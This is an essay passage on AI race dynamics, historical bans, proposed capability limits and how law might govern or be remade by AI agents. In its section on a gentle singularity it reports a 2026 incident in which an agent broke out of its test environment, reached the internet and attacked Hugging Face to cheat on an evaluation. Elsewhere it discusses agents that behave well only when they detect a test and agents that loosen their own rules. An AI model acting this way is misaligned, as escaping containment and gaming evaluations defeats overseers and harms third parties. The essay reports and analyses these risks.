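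The result changes if someone can punish cheating. Suppose an inspector takes 5 points from any company it catches continuing. Pausing becomes the better choice once the chance of being caught exceeds 20 per cent. The result also changes if companies expect uncontrolled superintelligence to harm its maker as much as anyone else. If that lowers the value of continuing alone from 4 points to 2, each company will pause as long as it trusts the other to do so.

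Trust becomes harder as more developers join an agreement. If 20 developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent.

Countries are also hard to restrain because no higher authority can reliably fine them. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on US-China rivalry, considers whether the race is more dangerous than the uncertain period before human-level AI arrives. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that both countries have put their own advantage ahead of cooperation on safety, and that the task now falls to "middle powers" such as Canada, Australia and countries in Europe. But those countries rely on technology from the companies they would have to restrain.

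National rivalry does not always favour speed, however. Another RAND publication describes the rivalry as five related races: to develop human-level AI, to gain military power from it, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world's AI industry, and to manage large-scale risks. If a government believed that developing human-level AI first could make it fail to manage those risks, it would have a selfish reason to slow down.

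In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem with known remedies. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies ran such races until regulators made them, rather than other people, bear the cost of their accidents. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which took more risks and fell behind partly because it then lost its licence. They admit that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm.

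These examples are good evidence about ordinary products but weaker evidence about superintelligence. Regulators learned from steamboat explosions that left most of the country unharmed, but they might not get a second attempt if a machine escaped human control. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, where governments have the strongest reason to race.

### What earlier bans achieved

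Scientists and governments have held back some technologies that people already knew how to use, such as editing human embryos to make genetic changes that their descendants would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. By the end of 2025, nobody else had announced such a birth.

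He Jiankui's experiment shows that a ban may not stop a determined individual. A strong version of the competition argument would predict that his violation would set off a race, but it did not. A country gains little by editing embryos before its rivals do, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by screening embryos instead, and any wider benefits would take a generation to appear. AI, by contrast, brings in revenue within months. Barnett and his colleagues claim only that bans cannot stop technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, so embryo editing does not refute their claim.

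Biological weapons are a harder test, because armies had already developed them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975 but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped draft the treaty, but secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth in 1992. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

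The treaty failed to stop one of its main sponsors from cheating for almost two decades, but most countries never built biological weapons, and no army is known to have used them on a large scale since it took effect. Armies could give them up without losing much, because germs act slowly, can infect the attacker's own side and add little to a nuclear arsenal. Few governments would say the same of AI, which can help with intelligence, logistics and cyberattacks as well as civilian work.

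In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since its core techniques are public and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They think encryption software is a closer precedent. The American government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions.

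This comparison fits existing models better than future ones. Anyone can copy a finished program, but developers train the most advanced models with huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find such a building more easily than a germ laboratory. Controls on these buildings would gradually become less effective as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips. A limit on data centres might therefore delay superintelligence by years without preventing it.

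The precedents are evidence against the idea that humanity always builds whatever it can. They cannot show whether people could hold back superintelligence permanently, since the oldest of these restraints has lasted only about half a century.

### From a call for prohibition to agreed limits

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and stronger statement than its 2023 letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The range of signatories suggests that a ban could appeal to voters in more than one party. The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, or how anyone would recognise a forbidden system before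 it existed.

On 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A court order against all five companies would remove each one's fear of falling behind the others, but it would not bind developers in China. The companies can keep training unless a court orders them to stop.

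On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They wrote that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

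Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually follow. If four successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as choosing at random among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement could forbid laboratories from going below a certain figure.

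Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way and still comply.

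Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI has surpassed people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other work. A usable limit would probably need several measures, including measures of abilities that could help a system escape control.

By early December 2026, these efforts amounted to a statement, a lawsuit and an exchange between two companies. Two leading developers were publicly discussing a limit on their own products, which is significant because, according to the competition argument, they have strong reasons not to. But neither had given up an advantage under such an agreement, and companies in the game described above would praise a joint pause while continuing to work.

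### A gentle singularity or a normal technology

Altman had taken a more relaxed view eighteen months earlier in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge used that image for a point beyond which nobody can forecast, but Altman made several forecasts. He expected systems that produce new insights in 2026, and possibly robots doing useful work in the physical world in 2027. He also expected that people in the 2030s would still "love their families" and swim in lakes.

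He argued that the singularity "happens bit by bit" because people quickly get used to each new ability. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and added a physical loop in which robots build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He planned to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not say what should happen if superintelligence was ready before alignment was solved, but his later proposal for limits addresses that case.

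Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change, but for a different reason. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. Researchers can invent methods quickly, but companies have to build products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, and their judgement that AI had only modestly affected real software engineering no longer holds at the leading AI companies.

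The deeper disagreement is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Tools and knowledge make a modern person far more powerful than a prehistoric one with much the same brain. They conclude that people can use increasingly capable AI as another tool while restricting what it is allowed to do. Companies can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

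If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, machines could become much more capable without the loss of control that defines the technological singularity. Their argument is strongest for hospitals and banks, which can refuse to adopt a system until it proves reliable. It is weaker for systems that act without anyone's permission, and they accept in the later essay that attackers can use AI to cause harm before organisations adopt it.

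An incident in July 2026 tested both views. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, denied that this was the singularity, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. OpenAI's ability to shut it down supports the view that people keep control through several layers of defence, although the escape shows that one of those layers failed at a company with strong reason to maintain it.

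Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to AI's harms than restrict who may build it. They would strengthen defences against cyberattacks, screen orders for dangerous biological materials, and require companies to report failures. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, interprets their position as saying that new AI safety laws would be premature. That interpretation fits their opposition to licensing powerful models, but not their support for mandatory transparency and legal protection for whistleblowers.

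### AI agents that use and make law

Legal scholars have started to ask what would have to change if AI agents acted at superhuman speed and scale. Kolt imagines a founder who starts a company with agents instead of employees. One agent collects market data from websites and may break their terms. Another searches patent databases, then designs a product that may infringe a patent. A third prepares financial forecasts that may mislead investors. The agents are not legal persons and no court can hold them responsible, but they are subjects of law in practice because their actions can comply with it or violate it.

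AI agents become consumers of law when they need legal tools. A data agent, for example, might sign a contract for non-public information and demand a refund if the seller fails to deliver it. Agents cannot currently sue in their own name, but several online services already let them hire people to act for them.

Finally, agents can make and enforce law by drafting statutes, interpreting contracts and identifying tax evasion. An agent that helps to write financial regulations could loosen the rules that apply to its own transactions. Kolt finds an early example of AI helping to write its own rules in the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, since the company lists several Claude models among the document's authors.

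Ordinary deterrence may not work on such agents. Developers may be reluctant to build in penalties that cost them money, people may be unable to switch off a machine more capable than they are, and the penalty may not change how a machine behaves. Kolt considers an alternative based on Hart's idea that people in a working legal system treat rules as standards for their own conduct, not merely as predictions of punishment. An agent that did the same would follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. But nobody knows how to build one reliably, or how to distinguish it from an agent that behaves well because it has detected a test.

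AI agents may change the law, and the law may change how developers build agents, a process Kolt calls legal coevolution. He compares the agents to corporations, which gained legal recognition because it was useful and then used their power to influence the law. Some scholars would give AI agents the right to make contracts and own property, so that the agents gain more from cooperating with people than from harming them. Kolt warns that these rights could also help agents remake the law for their own purposes, until people could no longer understand it or take part in it. He wants researchers to study how to protect human agency during this coevolution.

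His account supports the claim that superintelligence would change law a great deal, but not the claim that law would become complete. The agents he describes might produce rules so quickly that nobody knows what the law is, or rules that people cannot understand or obey.

### *Superjustice* and the earlier programme

Alarie's proposals have changed since 2016. In *LexOptima* (2025), he and Becher outlined a model in which communities help supply the data and algorithms that generate law in real time, with human oversight. *Superjustice*, which Oxford University Press scheduled for publication in July 2026, develops a similar programme. The publisher describes a "hybrid" system in which people and AI work together, law adapts to individual circumstances, and communities gain power through decentralised governance. Its framework is called CRISPR-J, short for Cost-effective, Rapid, Inclusive,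 Smart, Predictive, Resilient Justice.

Prediction is still one of the framework's aims, and personalised law resembles the micro-directives that Alarie, Niblett and Yoon had proposed. The main change is in the goal. In 2016 Alarie forecast a complete specification of the law, but the publisher's description of *Superjustice* emphasises access and participation and does not mention completeness. A community that keeps revising its rules will keep creating new questions about what they mean, so more participation could make the law less certain.

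In a related article in the *University of Toronto Law Journal*, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Becher and Alarie suggest that AI agents could warn people about legal risks before harm occurs. They also discuss "algorithmic constitutionalism", in which AI systems embed and enforce constitutional rules that only courts now interpret. They conclude that design choices will determine whether such agents serve the public. This position is more modest than the claim that the singularity is inevitable, because designers can also decide against a feature.

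### Whether superintelligence would require complete law

If "required" means a predicted consequence, the claim is that the technological singularity must lead to the legal one. Alarie never argued this. His forecast relies only on more data and better inference, so the legal singularity could arrive without superintelligence.

Superintelligence could also arrive without the legal singularity. Suppose a legal system faces 100,000 new questions a year and can immediately answer 99 per cent of them, leaving 1,000 open. Then AI agents make so many new kinds of deal that the number of questions rises to 10 million a year. If the system improves enough to answer 99.9 per cent of them, 10,000 remain open. The law would be closer to functional completeness in the share of questions it answers, but courts would have ten times as many unsettled questions.

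More capable AI doesn't automatically change legal institutions either. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of companies starting to store their documents electronically. Better search tools could have made it cheaper for the two sides in a lawsuit to exchange evidence, but there were far more documents to search, and lawyers could drive up the other side's costs by requesting or handing over too many. Superintelligent lawyers on both sides could do the same on a larger scale.

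In its second sense, "required" means necessary to keep order or control. Superintelligence would probably require some new law in this sense, but many proposals, including several described in The Regulatory Review, rely on ordinary legal methods. Maarten Herbosch, of KU Leuven, thinks courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, so that existing product law would cover much of the harm. Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require agents that serve consumers to keep records and to act only within permissions that the user can withdraw.

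Kolt (2026) adds in the *Notre Dame Law Review* that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure to make their actions visible and to assign liability for them. This could include a register linking each agent to a responsible company. If an agent then emptied a customer's bank account, a court could order the company to pay even if the statute's drafters had not foreseen how it happened. Judges would still be applying open-ended standards after the event, a method that, according to the combined argument, cannot govern such machines.

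A better argument for complete law starts with machines built to obey the law. Such a machine has to work out what the law requires, and a vague standard leaves it to guess. A machine built to seek profit within the law might instead search millions of transactions for gaps. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier's warning that some schemes to exploit such gaps could be "beyond human comprehension". Defenders of complete law could therefore argue that removing the gaps is the only defence.

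But a machine that respects the law can stop and ask a person when the answer is unclear, and O'Keefe and his colleagues expect law-following agents to seek help in difficult cases. A very detailed code gives a machine looking for loopholes more wording to exploit, as governments found with tax avoidance. And if people cannot make a machine obey, completing the law will not change that. The premise that only complete law could govern superintelligence therefore fails for machines that cooperate and for machines that nobody can control. It is most plausible for machines that people can control only by acting very quickly.

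The third sense is moral, and the case for it rests on existing injustices. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but one of the options is "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, but an appeals court removed the order protecting them from the state's rules against practising law without a licence.

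This is a strong reason to let volunteers and software give simple advice. Lawmakers could allow that now, without superintelligence or complete law. Someone who says that justice demands the legal singularity has to show that smaller reforms would leave a serious injustice in place and that complete law would remove it.

### Fast machines and slow institutions

The best argument for connecting the two singularities is about speed. An AI agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes about 605 million in the week a regulator might need to arrange a hearing. If each decision causes a tiny loss to a different person, nobody may notice until the total is enormous. Courts could also become slower, because AI produces legal filings too. Curl and colleagues expect judges who face many more filings to take longer over each case or delegate more of the work. Law applied only after the event would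 then come too late, and a defender of the legal singularity can argue that only machines could apply it in time.

Stock markets have already dealt with a version of this problem. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within an hour, and automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too far. They work at machine speed without having to determine whether anyone broke the law, and the halt gives people time to find out what caused the movement. Other fast systems could have similar limits on how much they may spend, copy or change before a person approves.

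Machine enforcement of every rule would bring its own dangers. Kolt describes "perfect enforcement", in which agents detect and punish even the smallest violation. People could no longer draw attention to an unjust law by openly breaking it, and someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might be penalized before a judge heard the case. Slow procedures protect people here, and Markou considers such delay necessary for law to be legitimate.

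Using AI to supervise AI agents is useful, but the supervisor may share the agent's faults. Suppose an agent breaks the law in one decision out of 100, and a separate system misses one violation in 100. Then one decision in 10,000 is an undetected violation. If both systems are built on the same underlying model, the supervisor may miss half of the agent's violations, which raises the figure to one in 200. Kolt expects a few companies' models to underlie most agents, so a fully automated legal order could work quickly but repeat the same mistake across many agents.

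Delay also has drawbacks. It protects people only if the machine stops while they deliberate, and a government that believes a rival's military AI will act without delay may refuse to delay its own. In civilian life, delaying every decision would destroy much of AI's value. Fairfield's *Runaway Technology* treats law as a social technology that people can improve so that it keeps up with technological change, which leaves room for rules that set different speeds for different uses. A government could let agents make routine purchases immediately but require a day's delay and a named person's approval before they change the controls of a power grid.
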